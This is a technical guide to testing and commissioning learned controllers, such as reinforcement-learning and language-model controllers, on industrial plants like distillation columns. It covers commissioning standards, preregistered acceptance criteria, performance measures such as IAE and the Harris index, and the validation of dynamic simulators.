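# Testing and commissioning learned controllers for industrial plants

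## What a learned controller does in a plant and how control systems are normally commissioned

A learned controller is control software that gets its behaviour from training on plant records or a simulator, instead of following rules an engineer wrote, as older control software does. In a chemical plant, a water utility or a large building, it adjusts flows, temperatures and levels, either by moving valves itself or by changing the targets of simpler controllers below it. Testing means finding out how the software behaves before anything depends on it, and commissioning means bringing it into service on the real equipment. Industry has established routines for both, but it designed them for software that people can read, and they suit learned controllers poorly.

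### A distillation column and its controls

A distillation column is a steel tower, often tens of metres tall, that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The mixture enters partway up a stack of trays inside the tower. A steam-heated exchanger at the bottom, called the reboiler, boils the liquid. The vapour rises through the trays and becomes richer in the component that boils more easily, until a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as product. The rest, called the reflux, runs back down the tower and washes the heavier component out of the rising vapour. The heavier product leaves at the bottom.

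Sensors measure the temperatures, the pressure, the flows, the liquid level at each end and sometimes the composition. Valves set the flows of steam, reflux, cooling water and the two products. In a control loop, software compares a sensor's measurement with a setpoint, the value that the loop has to hold, and moves a valve to reduce the difference. The loops run in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers, which also supply the screens in the control room. When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm calls the operator. If the pressure keeps climbing to a dangerous limit, an interlock, which is a fixed automatic action independent of the controller, shuts the steam valve regardless of what the loops or the operators are doing. The loops, optimising software and people that run the column today make up the incumbent controller, and a learned controller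 has to improve on it to be worth installing.

### PID, model predictive control and reinforcement learning

Most loops use a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the output to the valve is u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt). The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer tunes three numbers, Kp, Ki and Kd, and can check each one. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) attributes PID's continuing dominance to its simple structure, ease of implementation and robustness over a wide range of conditions. But each loop handles only one measurement, and on a distillation column this causes trouble because the loops affect each other. More reflux purifies the top but also sends extra liquid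 to the bottom, where another loop responds with more steam, which disturbs the top again. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, gives a measure of this coupling for Column A, a standard simulated column with 40 stages. The measure is the effect of reflux on top purity when the boiling rate is fixed, divided by its effect when a second loop holds the bottom purity constant. This ratio would be 1 for independent loops. It is about 36 for Column A, so nearly all of the effect disappears once the second loop is working.

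Model predictive control (MPC) handles the coupling with an explicit model of the column. Every few minutes it predicts how the column will respond to a series of possible moves, solves for the series that keeps the measurements closest to target within stated limits, makes only the first move, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. At Column A's normal operating point, Rosenthal's MPC outperformed carefully tuned PID loops in all five scenarios, and the accumulated deviation from target fell from 0.836 to 0.122 mole-fraction minutes. No single set of tuning weights performed best both there and at operating points further away. MPC software also has no information about anything it cannot measure. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, the human-factors engineer Dave Strobhar recalls an operator who had to deal with a broken belt on an overhead cooler.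 The operator knew that the control software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, so he or she adjusted its model to hold the rates steady and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. A second operator, on the same type of unit, could not explain a feed cut beyond saying that the software had made it.

Reinforcement learning optimises in advance. A training program tries moves on a simulator, scores each by its cost (such as lost purity or wasted steam), and over many trials adjusts a function, the policy, that turns the state of the column into a move. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the problem as a search for the policy π that minimises E[Σ φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁)], the expected sum of the costs φ over states x and control moves u, while at every step the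 state stays inside its permitted region with probability at least 1 − δ. They point out that standard reinforcement learning does not in itself guarantee stability or remove a lasting offset from the setpoint. They also consider the usual way of adding constraints insufficient for most engineering systems, because it satisfies them only on average, and a column that meets its pressure limit on average can still exceed it at times.

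Some learned controllers are built by other methods. An engineer can fit a process model by machine learning and use it to optimise the control actions. Another example is Rosenthal's controller, which is a large language model.

### Above the loops or on the valves

A learned controller can sit above the existing loops and write their setpoints. Rosenthal's language model, for example, proposes purity targets for the top and bottom of the column every five minutes. A limiter slows the change, and the MPC underneath moves the actuators. The loops keep correcting small disturbances, which gives people time to notice a mistake, but they will also hold a bad setpoint just as effectively as a good one. The likely damage is off-specification product, wasted steam, and a slow drift towards a limit caused by two targets that each looked reasonable.

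The results on Column A show that such a controller can be good at one task and poor at another. The language model did much better than MPC at bringing the column to a new target away from normal conditions, at least at its strongest operating points, where its accumulated error was about 0.36 times that of MPC at the upper end of the confidence interval. Its error was about ten times larger when it had to hold the column steady against disturbances. At some operating points it failed entirely to hold the product specification, and the worst accumulated error reached 11.46, against roughly 0.38 for MPC. These results come from simulations of one column, and the size of the effects depends on the language model, although a second model also failed to reject disturbances.

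The other place for a learned controller is directly on the valves, as with the two valves in a Japanese butadiene plant that Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes. No other control loop then sits between a bad output and the equipment. Too much steam can flood the trays with liquid that the vapour holds up. A product valve that stays open too long can empty the bottom of the column and leave a pump running dry. The interlocks should still act, but they also stop production, and restarting a column takes hours. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) cites a small experiment that compared the two positions on a water tank. A language model that drove the actuator directly failed to regulate the tank. The same approach did better when the model only adjusted the gains of a PID controller, until the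 measurement began to drift and its updates became irregular. One water tank is weak evidence, but the result is what most control engineers would expect.

### How a plant accepts ordinary control software

Suppose a supplier has programmed a new DCS for the column. The system is formally checked first in a factory acceptance test (FAT) at the supplier's premises, then in a site acceptance test (SAT) after installation at the plant. In *The use of process simulation models in virtual commissioning*, a study of software testing at Dutch drinking water plants, Worm, Kelderman and colleagues report that the supplier usually leads the FAT in a development environment, with the user taking part towards the end, and the user usually leads the SAT on the live system. In a traditional FAT, the testers load the software onto a test controller and imitate the plant's signals with physical switches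 or a purpose-made tool. For the column, a tester would feed in a false high-pressure reading and check that the alarm appears and that the output to the steam valve switches to closed.

The incentive to find errors at this point is strong. Worm and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting an error costs five to a hundred times more once the software is in service. At the water company PWN, changes to control software caused 1.7% of the urgent alarms in 2010.

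The current international standard for these tests is IEC 62381, IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published this third edition in July 2024, and ISA's *Automation Systems in the Process Industry* (2026) is the identical American version. The tests are meant to show that the system meets its specification. Under the committee draft of the edition, IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2023), every new automation system has to go through a factory acceptance test, a site acceptance test and a site integration test, which shows that the subsystems work together. A factory integration test is optional. The parties have to document and agree on any open items before the system goes into operation. The checklists in the published standard cover paperwork, wiring, restarts, alarms, the changeover to backup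 units, the operator screens and the application program. Each fault goes on a punch list, with the corrective action, the party responsible and the date of completion.

Loop checks follow the SAT. IEC 62382, a companion standard to IEC (2024), covers them. A loop here includes the sensor, the logic, the actuator and the operator's display, and the check confirms that they work together. A technician might apply a known signal at a temperature transmitter on the column, read the value on the control-room screen, then command the steam valve to half open and have a colleague check the valve. Cold commissioning comes next, with water or an inert substance in the equipment, followed by hot commissioning with the real chemicals. The last stage is handover, where IEC's *Commissioning of electrical, instrumentation and control systems in the process industry* (2012) places a performance test and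 the owner's acceptance of the plant.

### Where the routine falls short

Both test standards exclude advanced process control, which IEC defines as techniques, including MPC, that take automation beyond single-loop control. On a plain reading, the exclusion also covers a learned controller that coordinates several loops. Passing the FAT, SAT and loop checks therefore shows that a column's signals arrive and its valves respond, but not that the controller's moves are good.

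Owners have commissioned MPC for decades despite this exclusion, so the gap in the standards cannot be the whole problem. With MPC, an engineer can open the model, check that more steam raises the temperature by a believable amount, and read the limits. A trained policy may consist of many thousands of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The specification can still demand results, such as a minimum purity or a maximum steam flow, but it does not state what the controller should do when the feed drops, so a tester cannot check that response against it. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), a policy's current move also gives no information about its later ones, and the policy usually does not treat the process limits explicitly as MPC does. A good training score cannot replace this kind of inspection,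 because *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* warns that a better score does not ensure a safe or robust loop. The opacity is also a problem in the control room. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, told Chemical Processing that an operator who cannot explain what the software is doing "is obligated to turn it off".

Behaviour outside the training data is a harder problem. A tester who tries an interlock just below and just above its limit has good reason to trust it at other pressures, because the same written rule applies to all of them. Two sensible moves by a trained policy are much weaker evidence that a third will be sensible. If the training covered feeds with 40 to 60% of the lighter component and a tanker delivers 30%, the policy will still produce a valve position, with nothing to show that it is a guess. *Principles for the Secure Integration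 of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government bodies, lists among the main risks that models lose accuracy on data unlike their training data, which can happen when the production process changes. The problem is worst during upsets, which are departures from normal operation such as a pump trip or a sudden change of feed, because a well-run plant has few of them on record.

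Retraining makes a new controller, because it can shift every number in the policy at once, and earlier passes no longer count for much. When a programmer changes only an alarm limit, the tester can concentrate on that alarm and whatever depends on it. Changes smaller than retraining can also matter. When Rosenthal changed one line of the language model's instructions, the share of runs that abandoned the specification fell from six in ten to none, and nobody could have known the size or even the direction of that effect without running the tests again. The model's step-by-step reasoning also stayed on despite a request to the hosting company's software to switch it off, so the controller under test did not quite match its settings. Rosenthal warns that commercial providers may also update a model silently between calls. A test certificate for such a controller would have to identify the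 exact weights, instructions, settings and host.

### From simulator to closed loop

Engineers can add further stages between training a learned controller and putting it into full use. They begin with a dynamic simulator, a model that computes how the column changes over time. In virtual commissioning they run the real control software against a simulated plant, and in hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing they connect the real control hardware too. In shadow mode the controller reads live data and logs the actions it would take, but nobody carries them out. In advisory mode operators see its recommendations and decide whether to follow them. In closed-loop mode its outputs go to the plant without a person entering them. The controller must stay within its authority, which is the set of variables, ranges and rates of change that the owner allows it to command. A fallback, usually the existing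 controller, takes over if the learned controller fails or an operator switches it off.

The early stages can include any upset that an engineer knows how to model, but their results are only as reliable as the model. The later stages use the real column, which runs normally most of the time, so they may include few upsets.

| Stage | Question it answers | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic simulator | Does the controller meet its criteria in normal running, in upsets, and when the model is wrong? | The developer, in time and money |
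| Virtual commissioning and HIL testing | Do the real software and hardware exchange the right signals, and does the fallback take over? | The supplier and the project budget |
| Shadow mode | What would the controller have done with live data from this plant? | The owner, slightly, through the new data connection; the incumbent controller still runs the column |
| Advisory mode | Do its moves work on the real column when an operator agrees to them? | The operators, who answer for each move, and the owner, who pays for lost product |
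| Closed-loop mode, narrow authority | Can it run part of the column within tight limits, and can operators take over cleanly? | The owner and the plant's staff, with alarms, interlocks and the fallback as protection |
| Closed-loop mode, full agreed authority | Does it keep working through seasons, feed changes, maintenance and upsets? | The owner, the staff and, if the protection fails, the plant's neighbours |

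## Setting the acceptance criteria before testing begins

At the end of each stage between the simulator and full authority, somebody decides whether the controller may go on to the next. By then the project team has usually spent months on it, and there are many ways to get a favourable result from plant data. Even an honest team can leave out the week with the unusual feed, report the average temperature error instead of the worst one, or compare against a month when the old controller had a sticking valve. The best protection is to write the pass conditions before the first test, in enough detail that two engineers working separately from the same data would reach the same verdict.

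A usable acceptance criterion specifies the measurement, the formula, the sampling interval, the period, any excluded events, the number to meet, the source of the data and what happens if the controller misses the number. "Keeps the column temperature stable" is too vague to be one. Imubit's *Process control with AI, from APC to closed loop*, a guide from a supplier of learned controllers, recommends that managers, process engineers and operators agree on what counts as a meaningful gain before any modelling starts.

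### Hard criteria and performance criteria

Failing a hard criterion should end the test, whatever else the controller has achieved. On a column, the hard criteria are that the process stays within its limits, the controller never causes an interlock to act, and the fallback takes over correctly every time. Performance criteria cover the benefits that justified the project, such as steadier temperatures, lower steam use, less off-specification product and fewer operator interventions.

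A single score that combines both kinds lets good performance offset a violation. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses the score f = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2r), where v is the violation rate, c measures the worst 5% of outcomes and r is the recovery time as a fraction of the run. A run fails if f is below 0.8. A violation rate of 10% lowers f by only 0.05, so a run with repeated violations can still pass if the other two terms are small. That may be tolerable on the paper machine simulated in the study, where a violation means paper slightly too heavy or too damp, but it would be a poor rule for the pressure in a distillation column.

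Jang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is rare in safety-critical plants because there are no principled criteria for deploying it. They propose a written "deployment contract" that specifies the mix of operating conditions, the highest acceptable probability of failure (0.05 by default), the tolerated chance of approving an unsafe controller (0.10) and the fallback. The verdict is deploy, do not deploy or abstain, and after an abstention the fallback runs the process. They have tried this only in simulation, but a plant can adopt the option to abstain without the statistics, and should never treat too little data as a pass.

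The criterion "no interlock demand caused by the controller" needs a rule for deciding the cause, because a trip can nearly always be blamed on something else. One workable rule counts every demand while the controller is in service, or within 30 minutes of its leaving service, unless an engineer from outside the project shows from the logs that something else caused it. The rule includes those 30 minutes because a controller can push the column towards a limit before handing it over to an operator. Even with a strict rule, a month with no counted demands puts only a loose upper bound on how often they occur.

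If the acceptance criteria allow no limit violations, the fallback also needs to take over before a limit is crossed. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The original rule-based controller takes over if the temperature in a storage tank leaves its permitted range, which is 45 to 85 °C during production, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. This protects the equipment, but it acts too late to meet a no-violation criterion. For a column with a pressure limit of 1.8 bar, the fallback could take over at 1.7 bar, with every takeover recorded.

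### Formulas for the usual measures

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) holds that a controller must meet criteria for setpoint tracking, control effort and robustness before it can work in practice. Most plants already collect the data for the first two. In the formulas below, e is the gap from setpoint, as in the PID formula, u is the valve position in per cent, Δt is the time between samples, and T is the length of the period.

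Integrated absolute error, IAE = Σ|e|·Δt, adds up the size of the deviation from target over time. A column that is 1 °C off target for 20 minutes has an IAE of 20 °C·min, the same as one that is 10 °C off for 2 minutes, although the larger deviation might have ruined the product. The acceptance criteria therefore need to limit the largest deviation as well as IAE.

Constraint-violation time is the sum of Δt over all samples outside the limits. GE Vernova's *Control Loop Performance Monitoring* (2020), the manual for a plant monitoring tool, reports it as a percentage and separately for each control mode, so time in manual control doesn't affect the controller's figures. Sometimes only violations in one direction matter. For example, Lademann and colleagues count only temperatures below the target when they assess the security of the heat supply.

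Valve travel is the total distance the valve moves per hour, Σ|u(k) − u(k−1)| / T, where k numbers the samples and T is the duration in hours. A valve that opens fully and closes again in an hour has travelled 200%. The manual for *Control Loop Asset Monitor (CLAM)*, an ABB tool, describes high travel as a sign of aggressive tuning. The tool also counts reversals of direction, which can lead to mechanical wear. Neither measure has a universal limit. Nash (2020), who runs the monitoring company Control Station, points out that even ten full strokes an hour cannot be judged excessive without knowing the process.

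The service factor is the time the controller was in service divided by the time it should have been. AIChE (2020), in a troubleshooting guide for chemical engineers, calls anything above 90% good, 50 to 90% non-optimal and less than 50% poor. The measure can be seriously misleading because it counts time when a controller is switched on but ineffective. Drawing on experience at Honeywell, Desborough and Miller report in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* that as many as 30% of model predictive controllers were out of use. A similar number were still switched on, but operators had tightened their limits until they could hardly move anything.

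If the learned controller on the column is on for 38,000 of the 40,320 minutes in a four-week period, its service factor is 94%. If its output was stuck at a limit or operators had clamped it for 9,000 of those minutes, the useful figure is 29,000 / 40,320, or 72%. GE Vernova's tool makes part of this correction by counting a loop as unused whenever it is in manual or its output is at 0 or 100%. The total minutes in the denominator can exclude planned shutdowns, but not the hours when operators switched the controller off because they disliked what it was doing.

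Operator interventions are easy to count because the control system's event log records most of them. Desborough and Miller count setpoint changes, switches from automatic to manual, direct changes to a valve, and changes to an MPC's limits or cost function.

### The Harris index

Variability depends on the disturbances as well as on the controller, so a small temperature variance may only mean a calm month. The Harris index, named after the chemical engineer Thomas Harris, corrects for this by using the dead time, which is the delay between a valve movement and the first sign of its effect. If a disturbance reaches the column now and the temperature takes three minutes to respond to the steam valve, no feedback controller can remove its effect during those three minutes. The variance that remains is the lowest achievable, and the index divides it by the variance observed:

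H = σ²mv / σ²y

An index H of 1 means that no feedback controller could make the temperature steadier, and values near 0 mean there is a lot of room for improvement. Harris and Seppala's *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques* uses η = 1 − H, for which 0 is the best score, so a criterion has to specify which version it uses.

The calculation needs only routine operating data and the dead time. An engineer fits a time-series model that expresses each deviation as a weighted sum of random shocks, y(t) = a(t) + ψ₁a(t−1) + ψ₂a(t−2) + … The weights that fall within the dead time are the same for every feedback controller. With a dead time of b samples, the minimum variance is

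σ²mv = (1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²₍b−1₎)·σ²a

where σ²a is the variance of the shocks.

For example, a learned controller might replace a PID loop on the column's steam valve to hold a tray temperature at its setpoint. The samples are one minute apart and the dead time is three minutes, so b = 3. If the fitted weights are ψ₁ = 0.8 and ψ₂ = 0.6, and the shocks have a variance of 0.02 °C², the minimum variance is (1 + 0.64 + 0.36) × 0.02 = 0.04 °C². An observed variance of 0.16 °C² under the PID loop gives an index of 0.25, and 0.05 °C² under the learned controller raises it to 0.80.

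A learned controller can score well on the performance index while moving the valve much more than the PID loop did. Suppose the PID loop moved the valve by 12% of its stroke an hour and the learned controller moves it by 90%. Over 8,000 operating hours a year, travel rises from 960 full strokes to 7,200. Harris and Seppala warn that minimum-variance control may call for unacceptably large valve movements, so a team that rewards a high index without limiting travel encourages wear.

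The setpoint can be wrong as well. If 110 °C is enough to meet the product specification and the controller holds 112 °C, the index stays at 0.80 while the column uses extra steam all year. The index also misses offset, a lasting gap between the measurement and its setpoint, because variance ignores it. Harris and Seppala therefore prefer the mean square error in the denominator. With an offset of 0.3 °C, the mean square error is 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14 °C², and the index drops from 0.80 to 0.29. Detecting a badly chosen setpoint still requires a separate criterion for steam or product quality.

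The product can also miss its specification despite a perfect index, if the lowest achievable variance is too large. The process itself then needs changing, for example by shortening the dead time. The index suits only controllers that are supposed to hold something steady. Desborough and Miller consider it virtually irrelevant for controllers that push a process towards its most profitable limit, as many learned controllers do. *Loop Performance Diagnostics*, a manual for another monitoring tool, warns that results from compressed data are unreliable, and plant historians commonly compress the data they store.

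### How good is the incumbent?

Most owners will want to know whether the learned controller beats their existing one. Published surveys suggest that existing controllers are often easy to beat. Around 2000, Honeywell assessed 26,000 PID controllers, and Desborough and Miller report that 16% were excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The other 36% were effectively not controlling anything, because they had been in manual or stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the data. Some of those were in that state for good reason. For example, a plant may use a bypass loop only at startup. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports a similar overall result, with only 40% of loops performing satisfactorily or optimally.

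Nash's more recent figures, from 116 plants, show better performance. About 14% of the loops spent most of their time outside their normal mode, 20% needed retuning and a further 25% had only fair tuning. The methods differ too much to show how far industry has improved. Honeywell and Control Station also both sell products for finding bad loops. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the loop a learned controller replaces was working well.

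Control Station (2017) reports that retuning one oscillating loop at a customer's plant cut valve travel from 110% to 5% an hour and average absolute error from 399 to 218 pounds per hour, a reduction of 45%. This is a vendor's success story and probably not typical. But if the plant had installed a learned controller on that loop instead, it could have credited machine learning with an improvement that was available from changing three tuning numbers. According to AIChE's guide, some of the benefit that people attribute to advanced control in general comes from repairs to the basic loops during the project.

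The fair procedure is to repair the valves and retune the loops first, then record the existing controller's performance and leave that controller unchanged until the comparison is over. Figures from before the repairs are worth keeping because the owner can use them to work out how much of the total gain came from maintenance.

Some acceptance criteria do not depend on the incumbent controller. According to Yokogawa's *Basic Control Loops Performance Monitoring*, the target IAE after a setpoint change is A(θ + λ), where A is the size of the change, θ is the dead time and λ is the desired time constant of the response. λ should be at least as long as θ. For a 2 °C change on the example column, with a dead time of 3 minutes and a desired time constant of 5 minutes, the target is 16 °C·min. Equipment makers supply other limits. In the Darmstadt network, the manufacturer specifies a minimum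 average run of three hours for the combined heat and power units, and Lademann and colleagues use this as their measure of wear.

### What the standards leave to the plant

The published scopes of guidance on control performance from NAMUR and the International Society of Automation (ISA) give no sign of a threshold for learned controllers. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, recommends a workflow, roles and minimum software requirements for monitoring and improving control loops in NE 152. Its announcement, *NE 152 is newly published* (2014), mentions no pass marks. ISA's *Proportional-Integral-Derivative (PID) Algorithms and Performance* (2023) includes performance measurements but expressly excludes alternatives to PID. The ISA-75.25 standard leaves a similar gap for valves. It defines tests of how they respond, but *Specifying Control Valve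 Performance to Achieve Desired Process Performance* notes that it does not help an engineer choose the specification for a given application.

Nash complains that industry lacks objective guidelines even for ordinary control loops. Imubit's guide states that "there is no universal formal benchmark" for validating a learned controller in advisory mode. Each plant therefore sets its own numerical criteria, as ENEOS did when it required at least 30 days entirely under AI control, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Because plants choose their own criteria, it is more important to set them before testing begins, since no outside body will notice if a plant changes them later.

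### Preregistered gates in a hotel

Preregistration, a practice best known from clinical trials, means recording the question, the method of analysis and the pass mark before collecting the results. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, applied it to a learned controller for the chilled-water valves of a hotel's air conditioning. The controller runs in shadow mode, and a new version trains every night on recorded data, starting from an earlier learned policy named 7E. For its first four weeks the team set these criteria:

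- The median distance between its valve commands and those of 7E is at most 5 percentage points.
- Saturation, meaning commands at the ends of the valve's range, stays below 10%.
- The error of the critic, the part of the learner that predicts future reward, is falling.
- When the controller departs from the incumbent by 5 points or more, the share of departures in the physically right direction (more cooling for a hot room, for instance) is no lower than in week one.
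- There are zero errors.

Anyone with the logs can check all five criteria, including the last, which requires an empty error file. But meeting them is weak evidence that the controller is good. The distance criterion compares the controller with 7E, another learned policy that has never controlled the building, and training already penalises departures from 7E. A 1% fall in critic error is enough to pass, and a direction score that starts low passes if it stays low. A broken logger would also leave the error file empty, so the check should include a deliberate test error. None of the criteria covers comfort or energy, because a controller in shadow mode affects neither. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that such tests can show that a controller is fit to take control. They have not yet published the four-week results.

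They report that fixing acceptance criteria in advance helped during earlier simulator work. In one run, the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the simulated building was not responding to the valve. They say that because the objective and evaluation were already fixed, they recognised defects like this one instead of tuning around them. This is one team's account of its own work, but it is plausible.

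Two other problems at their sites show what a criteria sheet has to cover. The team could not compute an energy result for the valve controller because a meter was awaiting repair. And the model they built to estimate energy savings had a bias of 7.85%, above its acceptance limit of 5%. They attributed the miss to a change in the building's energy use and deployed the model anyway. The explanation may well be right, but a limit can't block deployment if a good explanation is enough to override it. The sheet should therefore state what happens when a criterion is missed and how the criteria can be amended. A sensible amendment rule requires a dated reason and the signature of someone outside the project, and restarts the test period.

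### A criteria sheet for the column

The sheet below is for the steam valve controller. Its numbers are illustrative, and the incumbent's figures are for its performance after repairs and retuning. A real sheet's heading would also identify the exact policy file, the test period and the permitted exclusions (here, planned shutdowns announced in advance).

| Criterion | Pass mark | Data source |
|---|---|---|
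| **Hard: one miss fails the controller** | | |
| Time with column pressure above 1.8 bar | 0 seconds | Pressure transmitter, uncompressed 1-second data |
| Interlock demands in service or within 30 minutes afterwards, unless an outside engineer shows another cause | 0 | Interlock event log |
| Commands reaching the valve outside 30–70% open, or faster than 3 points a minute | 0 | DCS output log |
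| Forced switch-offs after which the fallback takes over within 5 seconds and moves the valve by no more than 1 point | 20 of 20 | Test record and DCS event log |
| **Performance: every line must pass** | | |
| Mean square error of tray temperature | At most 0.10 °C² (incumbent 0.16) | Temperature transmitter, uncompressed 1-minute data |
| IAE after a 2 °C setpoint change, four trials | At most 20 °C·min in each (target 16) | Same transmitter and the setpoint log |
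| Steam valve travel | At most 18% an hour (incumbent 12%) | Valve position feedback, 1-minute data |
| Steam per tonne of feed | At most 194 kg (incumbent 200 kg) | Steam and feed meters, calibrated before the start |
| Off-specification bottom product | At most 0.5% by mass (incumbent 0.8%) | Laboratory results and product flow meter |
| Operator interventions | At most 5 a week (incumbent 12) | DCS event log |
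| Service factor, with clamped or saturated time counted as out of service | At least 90% | Controller mode, limits and output log |

The controller from the worked example would pass on temperature, at 0.05 °C², but fail on valve travel, at 90% an hour. It would also fail on steam use, at 210 kg per tonne, if holding 112 °C took 5% more steam than the incumbent controller uses. If data were missing for any criterion, for example because the steam meter broke or only three setpoint trials were run, the result would be undecided and the incumbent would stay in service.

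The same sheet of acceptance criteria can be used at every stage, although not every line applies from the start. A simulator can produce figures for most lines. In shadow mode, the existing controller still determines the temperature and steam use, so those lines have to stay blank until the learned controller is controlling the valve.

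## Building a dynamic simulator and checking that it behaves like the plant

A simulator's results are useful only if the simulated column responds to valve changes much as the real one does. Engineers build the simulator from physics, plant data or both. Some of the usual checks on it are weaker than they look, because a model can closely reproduce a plant's records and still be wrong about how moving a valve affects the plant.

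### From one tank to a whole column

A dynamic simulator consists of equations for how fast each quantity in the plant is changing, and a program that adds up the changes. Most of the equations are balances: whatever enters a vessel and does not leave must accumulate inside. For a tank with cross-section A, liquid level h, inflow F and a valve on the outlet, the mass balance is

A·dh/dt = F − k·x·√h

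where x is the valve opening, from 0 to 1, and k depends on the size of the valve. The square root appears because flow through a valve varies with the square root of the pressure across it, and here the pressure comes from the depth of liquid. If a heater supplies heat at a rate Q, the energy balance gives the temperature T:

A·h·dT/dt = F·(T_in − T) + Q/(ρ·c)

where T_in is the temperature of the inflow, ρ is the liquid's density and c is its heat capacity.

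Suppose A is 2 m², the inflow is 0.6 m³ a minute and k is 1.2. With the valve half open, the level settles at 1 m, because 1.2 × 0.5 × √1 = 0.6. If an operator opens the valve to 60%, the outflow rises to 0.72 m³ a minute and the level starts to fall by 0.06 m a minute. The program calculates the fall in small steps, which is called numerical integration. With the simplest method and one-minute steps, the calculated level drops to 0.94 m, then 0.89 m, and eventually settles at 0.69 m. With ten-minute steps, the same equation gives 0.40, 1.12 and 0.31 m, and the swings keep growing, although the real level would fall smoothly. Commercial simulators use better methods, but a distillation column is still hard to simulate because its pressure changes within seconds and its compositions over hours.

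The column model needs balances for every tray. With two components and 40 stages, it has 80 differential equations just for the amount of liquid on each stage and its composition. The simulator also needs thermodynamic data to calculate the composition of the vapour that rises from a boiling liquid. Emerson Automation Experts' *Practical Requirements for Dynamic Simulator Accuracy* (2010), an article from a simulator supplier, warns that the choice of thermodynamic package can change the results dramatically. Equipment models describe how much heat the reboiler transfers, how a pump's flow drops as the pressure against it rises, and how long a valve takes to move.

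The last component of the simulator is a copy of the plant's control logic. According to an article by the simulator supplier GSE Systems in Engineer Live, a virtual DCS can reproduce the real one exactly, including the tuning constants and the operators' screens. The process models are then the main remaining source of error, and senior operators soon notice if the simulator doesn't behave like their plant.

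### First-principles, hybrid and data-driven models

A simulator built from balances like these is a first-principles model, and most of its cost is skilled labour. The software supplier AVEVA reports that the technical lead for a simulator of one glycol unit at Shell's Scotford site in Canada spent over 700 hours working with operators and an operations engineer.

A purely data-driven model is fitted directly to the plant's records, without modelling the physics. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) describes one trained on two years of data from a treatment plant near Copenhagen. Training took 6.5 minutes on one graphics processor, and the model predicts about 33 hours of operation in 1.2 seconds on an ordinary processor. Established mechanistic models of the same biology have many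 parameters and need expert calibration.

Hybrid models keep the mass and energy balances and use data to fit only what is hard to calculate, such as a reaction rate or the fouling of a heat exchanger. Engineers can also fit a fast surrogate model to the output of a slow simulator, but the surrogate will have the simulator's errors as well as its own.

| Type of model | Cost | Speed | Behaviour outside the data |
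|---|---|---|---|
| First-principles | High, mainly expert time for building and tuning | Can be too slow for training when it covers a whole unit in detail | Mass and energy still balance, but tuned quantities such as heat transfer may be wrong |
| Hybrid | Between the other two; needs both an expert and good records | Depends mostly on the physical part | The physical part still holds, and the fitted part may fail |
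| Data-driven | Low once the plant has good records | Very fast | Nothing keeps it physically possible unless the developer adds constraints |

The simulator needs to be fast because reinforcement learning takes many trials. If training takes 10,000 simulated days and the simulator runs 50 times faster than the plant, one computer needs 200 days. A team may therefore be tempted to use a faster, data-driven model, but such a model is least trustworthy in the unusual conditions that the controller most needs to practise. A sensible compromise is to train the controller on a fast model and test it on the most detailed physical model available.

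### Steady state, step responses and replay

Running the simplest checks first saves time, since a model that loses material will fail the harder ones for that reason alone. *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications* (2026) applies this order to simulators of ventilation systems specified by a language model. A specification that names a component missing from the library fails before the simulation runs. The simulation must then finish within a time limit and end in a physically possible steady state. The protocol compares each monitored quantity with a tolerance band only after these checks pass. In systems with a desiccant rotor, a wheel that dries incoming air, the moisture leaving one air stream must match the moisture entering the other within 5%. The wheel takes hours of simulated time to settle, so stopping the test early would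 mean checking the humidity before it reached its operating value. The tolerance bands come from reference models, so a pass shows agreement with another simulator and only indirectly with a real building.

The first check on the column model is its steady state. An engineer holds every input constant and compares the simulated temperatures, pressures and flows with plant data from a settled period, and repeats this at several feed rates. The balances must also close. If 10 tonnes of feed an hour leave as 4.1 tonnes of top product and 5.7 tonnes of bottom product while the levels stay constant, the model is losing 0.2 tonnes an hour. Emerson Automation Experts consider records from the plant historian the only valid basis for judging accuracy, provided that the equipment was set up the same way in the plant and the simulator. Agreement with the software used to design the column is weaker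 evidence, because that software also relies on a model.

The next check compares step responses, because a simulator can reach the correct steady state at the wrong speed. With the temperature loop in manual, an engineer moves the real steam valve by a few percentage points and records the dead time, the final change in temperature and how long the change takes, then repeats the test on the simulator. If the real dead time is three minutes and the simulated one is one minute, the learned controller may pick up corrections that make the real column oscillate. Step tests disturb production, so owners tend to allow only a few small ones, which leaves the simulator's response to large valve moves unverified.

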